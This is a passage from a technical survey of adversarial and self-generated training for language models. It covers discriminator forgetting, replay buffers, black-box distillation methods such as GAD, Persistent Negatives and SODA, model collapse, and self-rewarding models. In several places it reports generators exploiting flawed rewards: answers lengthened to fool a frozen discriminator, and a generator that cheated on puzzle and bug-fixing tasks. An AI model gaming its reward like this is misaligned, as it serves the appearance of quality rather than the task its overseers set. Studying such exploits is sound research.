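If a discriminator provides the only reward, a fully successful generator repeats its experts' mistakes as often as they make them. Lowering the sampling temperature can make the generator more accurate than the average expert when the experts make different mistakes, because it favours the most common answer. It doesn't help when most experts make the same mistake, and it can't produce an answer better than the best of theirs.

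An ideal discriminator gives a score of 0 to any solution that never occurs among the real samples, however good the solution is. When a generator's samples score higher than the real ones, the generator is usually exploiting a flaw in the discriminator. For example, PARED's frozen discriminator gave higher scores to answers nearly three times as long as the real ones.

With a verifier, VARL's generator can solve problems that its demonstrators couldn't, if the solutions look like theirs in the features that φ keeps. The discriminator doesn't receive the reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't have to resemble a human's. Damani and colleagues write that this sometimes gives "human-like policies with superhuman performance", but their results don't show it. The bug-fixing model passed the tests on 65 per cent of problems, while the human fixes are correct by definition. The stories won 22 per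 cent of comparisons, and 50 per cent would have matched the human writers. The model did better than its demonstrations only in that it cheated less often.

VARL also replaces the old ceiling with a softer one. If the only proper fix for a bug is to rewrite the function, the rewrite passes the tests but gets a low D, so the generator gets little reward for producing it. How much this limits the generator depends on the feature map, because the discriminator can only penalise differences that the map captures.

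## Discriminator forgetting and the use of stored samples

A frozen discriminator becomes easy to exploit, so VARL, RARO and the refitted version of PARED all keep training theirs. But updating the discriminator on the generator's latest samples can erase what it learned from earlier ones. If the latest samples no longer contain some old flaw, the discriminator may stop recognising it, and the generator can go back to it. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and they call the generator's repeated return to old patterns cycling.

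### How cycling works

Suppose the generator is a chat model with two habits that never occur in the real answers: it sometimes opens with a compliment to the user and sometimes closes with a needless summary. At first the discriminator wrongly gives answers with either habit a 0.7 probability of being real, compared with 0.5 for a plain answer. The generator happens to favor compliments first. The table gives invented scores for each habit in each round, after the discriminator has trained on that round's samples.

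| Round | Discriminator trains on | Habit in the new samples | Score of compliments | Score of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New samples | Compliments | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | New samples only | Summaries | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | New samples only | Compliments | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | New and stored samples | Summaries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | New and stored samples | Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After round 1, summaries earn the most reward, so the generator switches to them. If the discriminator then trains only on new samples, it learns to reject summaries, but nothing in the batch marks compliments as a sign of generated text. The update also changes weights that the discriminator had used to recognise compliments. Their score drifts back to 0.7, and round 3 repeats round 1. If half of the generated samples the discriminator trains on in round 2 come from round 1, both habits score 0.1, and a plain answer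 becomes the generator's best option.

The ideal discriminator gives an output the score p_real/(p_real + p_gen). For an output that occurs in neither the real samples nor the current generated ones, this formula gives 0/0. The training loss is then the same whatever score the discriminator gives that output, so training does not keep the score low.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed this forgetting on a small problem with real data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator covered only a small region at a time and moved around the circle indefinitely. After 3,500 training steps, the discriminator classified the generated points from step 3,000 as real. It gave high scores to points far from the current fakes, whether or not any real data lay there. In all ten runs on images of handwritten digits, the generated shapes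 also kept changing. A convolutional network trained on faces showed less forgetting.

They identify two causes of forgetting. The discriminator's updates use no information from earlier generated samples, and the current task can differ so much from earlier ones that learning it overwrites what the discriminator learned for them. Stored samples address the first cause directly. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) give a similar explanation in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, where they describe each version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator.

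The clearest evidence that stored samples matter for large language models is that RARO collapses into constant ties without its replay buffer. Their effect is easier to study in distillation, where several groups have trained similar models on almost the same data.

### Adversarial distillation from a teacher's text

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developers usually see only its text, not its token probabilities. The standard approach is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an adversarial alternative called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

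The training data contains about 200,000 prompts that people wrote in conversations on a public chatbot site, each with an answer from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. These answers are the only real samples, so the discriminator's outside standard is the teacher's text, including any mistakes and mannerisms in it.

Training begins with one warm-up pass through the data, during which the student learns from the teacher's answers through SFT and the discriminator learns to distinguish those answers from the student's. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output layer that converts the model's state at the last token into a single score.

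Two adversarial passes follow. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers, and the discriminator trains on eight pairs, each containing one of these answers and the teacher's. Its loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

where y_T is the teacher's answer and y_S is the student's. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which reads σ of the score gap as the probability that the first answer is the better one. SPIN's loss has the same form, but SPIN computes the scores from the student's own probabilities.

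The student then takes a policy gradient step with a small KL penalty. The reward is D(y_S), standardised within the group of eight. Unlike RARO's critic, the discriminator scores the student's answer without the teacher's answer as input. It uses pairs only in training.

### GAD compared with SFT

Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each test prompt and then rate both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' total, so 50 means the student and GPT-4o were rated equally. In the table, "chat" refers to held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and "other" is the average over three other sets of instructions.

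| Student | Before: chat / other | SFT: chat / other | GAD: chat / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT for every student. On the other instructions, it led by 1.1 to 1.9 points, and SFT hardly helped the Qwen models there. When people compared answers from three of the students, GAD's answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time in almost every match-up.

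The largest student also scored above its teacher, which got 51.7 on the chat prompts and 49.8 on the other instructions. Imitation alone shouldn't produce that result. Length may be part of the explanation, because the judge's instructions mention the level of detail. On the chat prompts, the GAD students' answers averaged between 372 and 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and about 320 for the SFT students. Chi and colleagues suggest that GAD preserves the original student's answer lengths. This fits the results on the other instructions better than those on the chat prompts, where every student's answers became longer. Chi and colleagues also selected checkpoints by GPT-4o score, within a limit on length, which favours models whose answers that judge scores highly.

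The GAD paper tested a frozen discriminator by training a student with SFT, training a discriminator on the student's answers for two passes, and then using that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator during training, prevented this runaway growth, although its students' answers still ended up longer than the teacher's.

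The two models also need to start at a similar level. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on chat prompts, slightly below SFT. Without the student's warm-up, it scored 49.7. A 3-billion-parameter student scored lower when trained against a 7-billion-parameter discriminator than against one of its own size, 47.8 compared with 48.9. Bou and colleagues found the opposite on Countdown-Code, where a much larger discriminator helped. Perhaps a stronger discriminator helps when it can check the answer rather than just detect small differences in style.

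### Keeping recent answers with Persistent Negatives

GAD discards the student's answers after each step. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent ones in a pool for the discriminator. The pool holds the latest 4,096 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Each step adds 256 comparisons, so the pool covers about 16 steps. Once the pool has enough entries, half of each discriminator batch is a random sample from it.

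The stored comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes the same amount of compute. The policy gradient still uses only the student's newest answers. Each stored answer also stays paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, so the teacher's text remains the standard.

Ma and colleagues offer three theoretical results. The first gives the score that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

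D*(y) = log( p_teacher(y) / q(y) ) + c

Here q is the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on, and c depends only on the prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise, while the latest student gives A only 20 per cent of the time. If the discriminator trains only on new samples from this student, A's score is 2.77 above B's. If stored answers with equal numbers of A and B are mixed in, A makes up 35 per cent of the student answers in the batch, and the gap falls to 2.01.

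Ma and colleagues present the smaller gap as a milder reaction to a temporary change in the student. But the size of the gap makes no practical difference in this example, because standardising a group with only two different scores gives the same rewards whatever the gap. They acknowledge that pooling matters when there are three or more kinds of answer, since it can then change the order or relative spacing of their scores. It can also matter with two kinds if it changes which one scores higher.

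The same formula explains another of Chi and colleagues' findings. When q is the current student, the student's average reward is −KL(p_student‖p_teacher), apart from the constant. This form of the divergence heavily penalises answers that the teacher would rarely give, but penalises a lack of variety much less. In their toy experiment, the teacher's distribution had several separate peaks and the student's had only one. The GAD student concentrated on a peak it could match, while the SFT student spread its probability over all of them. They regard this as an advantage for a small student, but it also means that GAD may lose some of the teacher's variety.

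The second result is that if half of the batch is old, the total loss is at least half of the loss on the old comparisons. Suppose a student used to invent facts and now refuses to answer instead. A discriminator trained only on refusals could forget how to recognise the invented facts without any increase in its training loss. With the mixed batch, if its loss on those old answers rose to 2, the total loss would be at least 1, so training would tend to restore what it had forgotten.

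The third result is that the pool makes the reward more accurate on average if it reduces random error by more than the squared bias it adds. This is correct but follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the experiments don't measure the two quantities separately.

### Gains and stability

Ma and colleagues trained two students on the teacher answers that the GAD team had released, using three random seeds for each method. In each pair of runs, GAD and the new method started from the same warmed-up models. Three other language models judged the results. The table shows average scores over the same four kinds of test prompt, on the same 0-to-100 scale.

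| Student and judge | Before | SFT | GAD | Persistent Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

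The pool improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. These results are not independent, because the judges rated the same answers. Still, the matched runs and the consistency across judges make a real gain likely. For the Qwen student, the pool's gain over GAD was larger than GAD's gain over SFT according to two of the three judges.

The stability evidence is thinner. Before each of 748 updates in one run, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's new one:

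| | GAD | Persistent Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Updates with accuracy below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

The discriminator's accuracy fluctuated less when the pool was used, but each discriminator faced a different student, so the smoother curve could come from either the discriminator or the student. GAD's discriminator fell below chance in fewer than 1 per cent of updates, so severe failures were rare even without the pool. Both discriminators averaged about 0.9 accuracy, so both students remained easy to distinguish from the teacher. The judges preferred the students trained with the pool, even though those students' answers were no harder to distinguish from the teacher's.

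Ma and colleagues also gave the two final discriminators the same answers to 128 prompts. The discriminators' rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool changed which answers earned more reward. This doesn't show that the changed rankings caused the better results.

Storing samples from the last 16 steps can make the discriminator react less to the latest batch, but it can't preserve what the discriminator learned 100 steps earlier. The experiment therefore supports using recent samples more than it shows that doing so stops long cycles.

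### The case for a single snapshot

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that distillation into small models doesn't need an adversarial loop. Their method first samples and stores one answer to each prompt from the original student. It then warms the student up with SFT on the teacher's answers and applies one pass of DPO, with the teacher's answer preferred and the stored answer rejected. The method uses no discriminator, and the student generates no new answers during training.

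This resembles a single round of SPIN, except that the rejected answers come from the model before its warm-up. T-SPIN also uses samples from its initial model, but alongside newer ones. SODA relies on a small student's original answers being nearly always worse than the teacher's. Chen and colleagues accept that this would fail for much larger students, and suggest that it becomes doubtful at about 72 billion parameters.

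Across four student models and four test sets, SODA matched or beat GAD's published score in 15 of 16 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 40 for GAD, and used 36.6 GB of memory per GPU instead of 50.4. Generating the stored answers took less than half an hour on four GPUs.

The difference in computing resources is large enough to be convincing, but SODA's lead in quality is not. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper rather than testing both methods themselves. They generated SODA's answers greedily, whereas Chi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Chen and colleagues also averaged the judge's ratings over both orders of presentation. Any of these differences could shift the scores by a fraction of a point. A direct comparison seems feasible, since Chen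 and colleagues used a GAD-trained Llama model to study internal activations.

They also describe GAD as fragile, mainly because a discriminator that is too strong or too weak gives a poor reward. GAD's dependence on its warm-up supports this concern. But Chi and colleagues report stable training, and the accuracy measurements in *Persistent Negatives* show only occasional failures, so the stronger argument for SODA is that it needs less compute.

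SODA's ablations are easier to interpret because they all use the same evaluation method. The table shows scores on chat prompts for different sources of rejected answers.

| Source of rejected answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original student, sampled once | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Original student from the other model family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
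| Student's answers refreshed at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student's answers refreshed at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |

The student's own answers work best, presumably because they contain the mistakes it makes. Surprisingly, replacing them with fresher answers made the results worse, and the later replacement did more harm. Chen and colleagues explain that the improved student's answers are closer to the teacher's, so the contrast between the two becomes less useful.

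This conflicts with SPIN, where new samples helped, but it doesn't show that a discriminator would do better with old samples alone. As the student improves, both DPO and SPIN penalise more good answers. GAD has less of this problem because it rewards its student, as SGALM rewards its generator, for how new answers score relative to one another.

SODA and *Persistent Negatives* agree that a student's old answers are useful, but disagree about whether new ones are also needed. No experiment compares the two methods directly, and their scores come from different judges.

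### Which samples to keep

Mixing old and new samples in equal parts predates language-model discriminators. Liang and colleagues trace the practice to Shrivastava and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to train on simulated images. They reasoned that a generated sample is still generated, however old it is. Recent methods differ mainly in how old the stored samples can be.

| Method | First half of the generated samples | Second half |
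|---|---|---|
| Persistent Negatives | Current step | Roughly the last 16 steps |
| RARO | Current step | All earlier steps |
| VARL | A buffer of the latest samples | A random subset of all samples so far |

VARL's second buffer is a reservoir, which gives every past sample about the same chance of being in it. The usual way to build one with room for k samples is to accept the nth sample with probability k/n and have it replace a random stored one. On average, the reservoir has the same mix of sample ages as RARO's full history, but it uses a fixed amount of memory. VARL stores only answers that pass the verifier.

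The difference matters when a flaw appears only briefly. In the puzzle experiment, VARL's generator began to cheat around step 30 of roughly 117. If the cheating lasted ten steps and a similar number of answers passed the verifier at every step, samples from that period would still make up about 9 per cent of the reservoir at the end. A pool covering only the most recent 16 steps would have lost them by about step 56.

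Fanconi and colleagues divide the stored samples differently in R-AIRL, keeping positive reasoning traces in one buffer and negative ones in another. This suits their labels, which depend on whether the final answer is correct as well as on who wrote the trace. The negative buffer could also keep wrong answers available to the discriminator once the generator makes few mistakes.

Liang and colleagues propose storing information about the discriminator's weights instead of the samples. Their method adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

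(λ/2) Σ Sᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ̄ᵢ is an average of its earlier values, and Sᵢ estimates how important the weight was for recognising earlier samples. Important weights therefore change more slowly. Older information gradually counts for less, because the first versions of a discriminator are poor and shouldn't constrain later ones for ever. The method improved the generation of images and short captions.

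For a large language model, storing text takes much less memory than the penalty does. The penalty needs two extra numbers for every weight, or 14 billion for a discriminator with 7 billion weights. The pool in *Persistent Negatives* holds at most about 21 million tokens, assuming every prompt and answer has the maximum length.

### The cost of old samples

In a batch of fixed size, every stored sample takes the place of a new one, so a half-and-half mix halves the number of new samples the discriminator sees. If the old samples are much worse than the new ones, they are easy to reject, and the discriminator learns little from them about how the new samples still differ from real data.

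Old samples can also distort the reward. In the earlier two-output example, A makes up 70 per cent of the real samples. If the generator has just raised its share of A from 50 per cent to the correct 70, a discriminator trained only on new samples would score A and B equally, and the generator would stay at 70 per cent. But if half of the generated samples in the batch come from the time when A was at 50 per cent, A makes up only 60 per cent of them. By the formula for D*, A's score is then 0.44 higher than B's, so the generator keeps moving towards A. With the same old samples in the batch, the scores become equal only when the generator produces A 90 per cent of the time.

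This error is temporary if the store takes in new samples. As more of the stored samples contain too much A, the discriminator begins to favour B again. This happens within a few steps with a short pool, but takes longer with a store of the full history because the early samples stay in it. Keeping a longer history therefore protects better against exploits the generator used earlier, but represents the current generator less accurately. VARL's two buffers are a reasonable compromise, although its reported ablations test the feature map, the KL penalty and the reward formula, not the buffers.

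VARL also skips the discriminator's update whenever the discriminator's accuracy on the latest batch is 80 per cent or higher. This keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator, and fewer updates also mean fewer chances to overwrite what it learned earlier. GAD's discriminator had an average accuracy of 89 per cent, so under this rule it would have skipped most of its updates.

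These measures don't remove every oscillation. When VARL's discriminator read full stories instead of descriptions, the length of the stories still swung widely, presumably with the same buffers in place. *Right in the Right Way* lists instability among the method's limitations and says engineering reduced but didn't eliminate it.

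## What real samples contribute, and what happens without them

A replay buffer holds old generated text, and the discriminator trains on it with the label "fake". Generated text can also end up with the label "real". A developer who is short of human text might pad the real set with a model's earlier output, and text collected from the web already contains some generated text. Each generated sample labeled "real" changes the distribution that the generator is trained to match.

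### How anchoring sets the target

Suppose that a share α of the "real" set is genuine and the rest is the generator's own output from the previous round, with distribution p_old. The discriminator then compares the generator with the mixture

m(z) = α · p_real(z) + (1 − α) · p_old(z)

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof still applies with m in place of p_real, so the equilibrium is p_gen = m. Subtracting p_real from both sides gives

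p_new(z) − p_real(z) = (1 − α) · ( p_old(z) − p_real(z) )

Each completed round therefore multiplies the generator's error by 1 − α. In the two-output example, where A makes up 70 per cent of the genuine samples and the generator starts at 50 per cent, the probability of A changes as follows:

| Genuine share α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds until the error is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
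| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.598 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.506 | 299 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Never |

With α = 0, the discriminator must separate two sets of samples from the same distribution. Its best output is 0.5 for every sample, and equal scores give a policy gradient no direction. The game is at equilibrium even though the generator is wrong by 20 percentage points. A discriminator at chance level therefore shows at most that the generator matches whatever is in the "real" set.

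These figures are based on the assumptions that samples are unlimited and that the generator matches the mixture in every round. They still show that having only a small share of real samples slows learning but doesn't change the end result.

### How sampling erodes variety

With finite samples, a generator that learns only from itself doesn't stay at 0.5. Take a model that gives A the probability p, draw n samples from it, and refit the model to them by counting. The new probability p′ equals p on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n. A simple measure of variety is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model produces only one output. Its expected value after refitting is

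E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/n)

Each round removes a fraction 1/n of the expected variety. With n = 100, half of it is gone after about 69 rounds, and with n = 10,000 after about 6,900.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that this process eventually yields a sample with only one kind of output, after which the model can't produce anything else. A model that starts with the correct probability of 0.7 for A ends up producing only A in 70 per cent of runs and only B in the other 30 per cent. The average probability of A over many runs stays at 0.7 throughout, so it doesn't show that each run loses one of the outputs. Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An output with probability 0.01 is missing from a sample of 100 about 37 per cent of the time, and the refitted model then gives it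 probability zero.

A little real data prevents this. Let each of the n samples come from the real distribution with probability α and from the current model otherwise. The expected variety then settles at a fixed share of the real variety:

1 − 1 / ( n · (1 − (1 − α)² · (1 − 1/n)) )

| Genuine share α, with n = 100 | Long-run variety, as a share of the real variety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 66% |
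| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 1 | 99% |

At α = 0.01, each round contains one real sample on average, which is enough to keep two thirds of the variety. Individual runs still vary widely around the correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The calculation assumes that each round uses newly drawn real samples. A fixed set would pull the model towards that set's proportions, including any sampling error.

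### Too few real samples

A high share of real samples doesn't help much if there are few of them, because the discriminator then trains on the same ones repeatedly. In GAD, for example, each teacher answer appears in 16 comparisons over the discriminator's two adversarial passes, but most student answers appear in only one. A large discriminator can reduce its loss by memorising the repeated texts, and the generator can then earn a reward only by copying one of them.

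The risk that a discriminator memorises the real samples depends on its own size as well as the size of the real set. PARED's discriminator has only 44 weights and a constant, so it can't memorise 4,000 answers. SGALM's smallest experiment used a 3-billion-parameter discriminator and about 120 Python tasks, which it could easily memorise. Wu and colleagues' check for memorisation used GSM8K, their largest training set.

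The generator can also overfit a small dataset. On GSM8K, Wu and colleagues found that all their baselines began to lose accuracy within four rounds. SPIN and two other methods that only generate new answers to the existing questions became less accurate than the starting model, while methods that also generate new questions remained more accurate than it. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the new problems, though the methods also differ in other ways.

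Padding a small set of real samples with generated text would give the discriminator more training data, but the generator would correct its error more slowly. At α = 0.2, the set is five times as large, and by the mixture formula the generator corrects only a fifth of its error per round.

### Experiments on repeated retraining

Most of the evidence on self-generated data comes from a simpler loop with no discriminator. A model generates a data set, a new model trains on it by maximum likelihood or a similar objective, and the process repeats. Researchers call the resulting damage "model collapse".

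Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and the next generation trained on these continuations. With no original text in the later training sets, perplexity on real test articles rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The runs that kept some original data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.

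Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned very high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the first model continued to write about churches, but the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

Even the version without original training text used real data, because the prompts in every generation were blocks of the original human-written articles. A loop that also generated its own prompts might have deteriorated faster. The experiment also chose continuations by beam search, which favors high-probability text and so reduces variety by itself.

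Alemohammad et al. (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three training loops for image models. The first used only synthetic images, the second combined synthetic images with a fixed set of real ones, and the third added new real images in every generation. The researchers concluded that quality or variety declines unless each generation receives enough fresh real data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports that only the third loop avoided the decline.

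A fixed set of real data can be enough if the first model is good and the share of real data is large enough. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that retraining then stays close to the best achievable model. The paper's image models kept about the same quality on an even mix of real and synthetic images as on real images alone, but deteriorated on synthetic images alone. The two-output calculation needs only a positive share of real data because its model can represent the data exactly and its samples are unlimited, whereas the paper allows for models that fit imperfectly and for finite samples.

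In most of these experiments, new synthetic data replaces the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept all earlier data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their "real" data was text from stronger models. Each round added a synthetic set as large as the original. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

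| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, data kept | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

By the fourth round, only a quarter of the accumulated data was original, yet the loss had fallen slightly. This may be because a larger data set means more training steps. Size alone doesn't explain why the loss didn't rise. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the first model's loss still rose to 2.18.

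Sampling at a low temperature did far more damage than ordinary sampling. In the two-output example, a temperature of 0.3 divides the log-odds by 0.3, so even with unlimited samples the share of B falls from 30 per cent to 5.6 per cent after one round and to about 0.008 per cent after two.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. With a first-model error of 1, the error after ten rounds is 10 if synthetic data replaces the earlier data each round, about 2.9 if the replacement set also grows each round, and 1.55 if the data accumulates. When data accumulates, the random error from round k affects 1/k of the data, so it adds 1/k² to the squared error. These terms add up to at most about 1.64 over any number of rounds.

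Gerstgrasser et al. also reexamined an experiment by Alemohammad et al. in which synthetic images accumulated alongside the real ones. Alemohammad et al. had concluded that fixed real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser et al. point out that the error levelled off. Their own results for images were less clear, because even with accumulation, an image model's error on photographs of faces kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its samples.

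### How much real data is enough

Recent answers range from 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent, partly because they describe different kinds of failure.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for a Gaussian model if each generation's synthetic data replaces the real data, and adds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. This is consistent with the variety table above, where 1 per cent is enough to keep the variety from falling to zero.

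The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result is much stricter than the first, but compatible with it. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a training set comes from a model that gives A the probability 0.5, and the rest is genuine. The target is then 0.6998 instead of 0.7. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error of 0.0002. Beyond about five million samples, it is larger than the sampling error, so more data hardly helps. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, not that it gets worse.

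Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a loop that keeps adding human and synthetic data in a fixed ratio μ. They describe the model's distribution θ by

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

where θ₀ is the human distribution, τ applies the sampling temperature and ε is the training error. At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first two terms cancel. Without training error, the model then moves towards the human distribution at a rate proportional to μ. This is the continuous version of the mixture formula, and any positive μ is enough.

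Lower temperatures move the resting point itself. At a temperature of 0.3, solving the equation for the two-output example gives these values:

| Human share of the new data | Where a model that starts at 0.7 settles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.73 |

Human data prevents total collapse in all three cases, but the model reproduces the human distribution closely only when nearly all the new data is human.

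Marchi and colleagues derive a ratio that guarantees convergence to a small region, and conclude that models need more human data than earlier work implied. The earlier analysis used a distance measure that becomes meaningless for large vocabularies. For example, two distributions that are each uniform over a different half of 10,000 outputs do not overlap, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. The measure Marchi and colleagues use gives non-overlapping distributions the maximum distance, whatever the number of outputs.

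However, the guarantee is very conservative. For the two-output example at a temperature of 1 with no training error, it requires more than 22 human samples for every synthetic one, although the equation shows that any positive ratio works. The required ratio grows quickly with the number of possible outputs, so it would be impossibly large for whole texts. The ratio is sufficient, but the true minimum may be far lower.

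The type of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of large-scale pre-training, mixing natural text with rephrased natural text caused no visible decline, while textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those in the model-collapse literature. A rephrased passage keeps most of the content of the human original, so here too real data enters through the prompt.

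### What carries over to a discriminator

All these results concern models trained to reproduce generated text. In adversarial training, generated samples are normally labeled "fake", and the generator isn't rewarded just for copying them. SGALM, RARO and VARL all keep the generator's output out of their real sets, so α is 1 and the retraining results don't predict collapse for them. If such a generator loses variety, the more likely cause is an outdated or easily exploited discriminator.

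The results on temperature don't carry over directly either. A discriminator scores samples that already reflect the temperature, so if a low temperature makes A too common, A's score falls and the generator can adjust its probabilities to compensate.

Accumulation might even be harmful. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with a model already trained on the original data, so they only had to keep it from getting worse, but an adversarial generator usually starts some way from the target. Suppose the "real" set contains equal numbers of genuine samples, with A at 0.7, and samples from the starting model, with A at 0.5. The generator moves to their average, 0.6. Adding its output to the set then keeps the average at 0.6, so the error doesn't grow, but the generator never reaches 0.7.

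Plain retraining has an advantage when an output has almost disappeared. If the generator gives B a probability of 0.001 and B makes up 30 per cent of the real samples, maximum likelihood training raises B's probability every time B occurs in the data. A discriminator would give B a score of 0.997, but a policy gradient can use that score only after the generator has produced B. With eight answers per prompt, the generator produces B for about one prompt in 125. SPIN doesn't have this limitation, because its loss contains the probability of the real answer.

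### Models that judge themselves

Some methods drop the comparison with real samples during the training loop. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. DPO then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94 per cent before the first DPO round to 15.38 per cent after it and 20.44 per cent after the second. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggested to Yuan and colleagues that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

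Most of the outside signal came before the loop, when the model trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. A separate, fixed chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 helped choose when to stop each round.

The training signal weakens over successive rounds. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers of a self-rewarding Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar, and the DPO gradient disappears as they converge.

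Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's. They also look for better preferred answers in a temporary copy that has been trained further. After two rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, was 29.44 per cent, compared with 19.69 per cent for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of compute. T-SPIN and SODA use the initial model's answers in a similar way. Training moves the model away from those answers, but unlike real samples they don't provide a target, so the direction still depends on the model's own scores.

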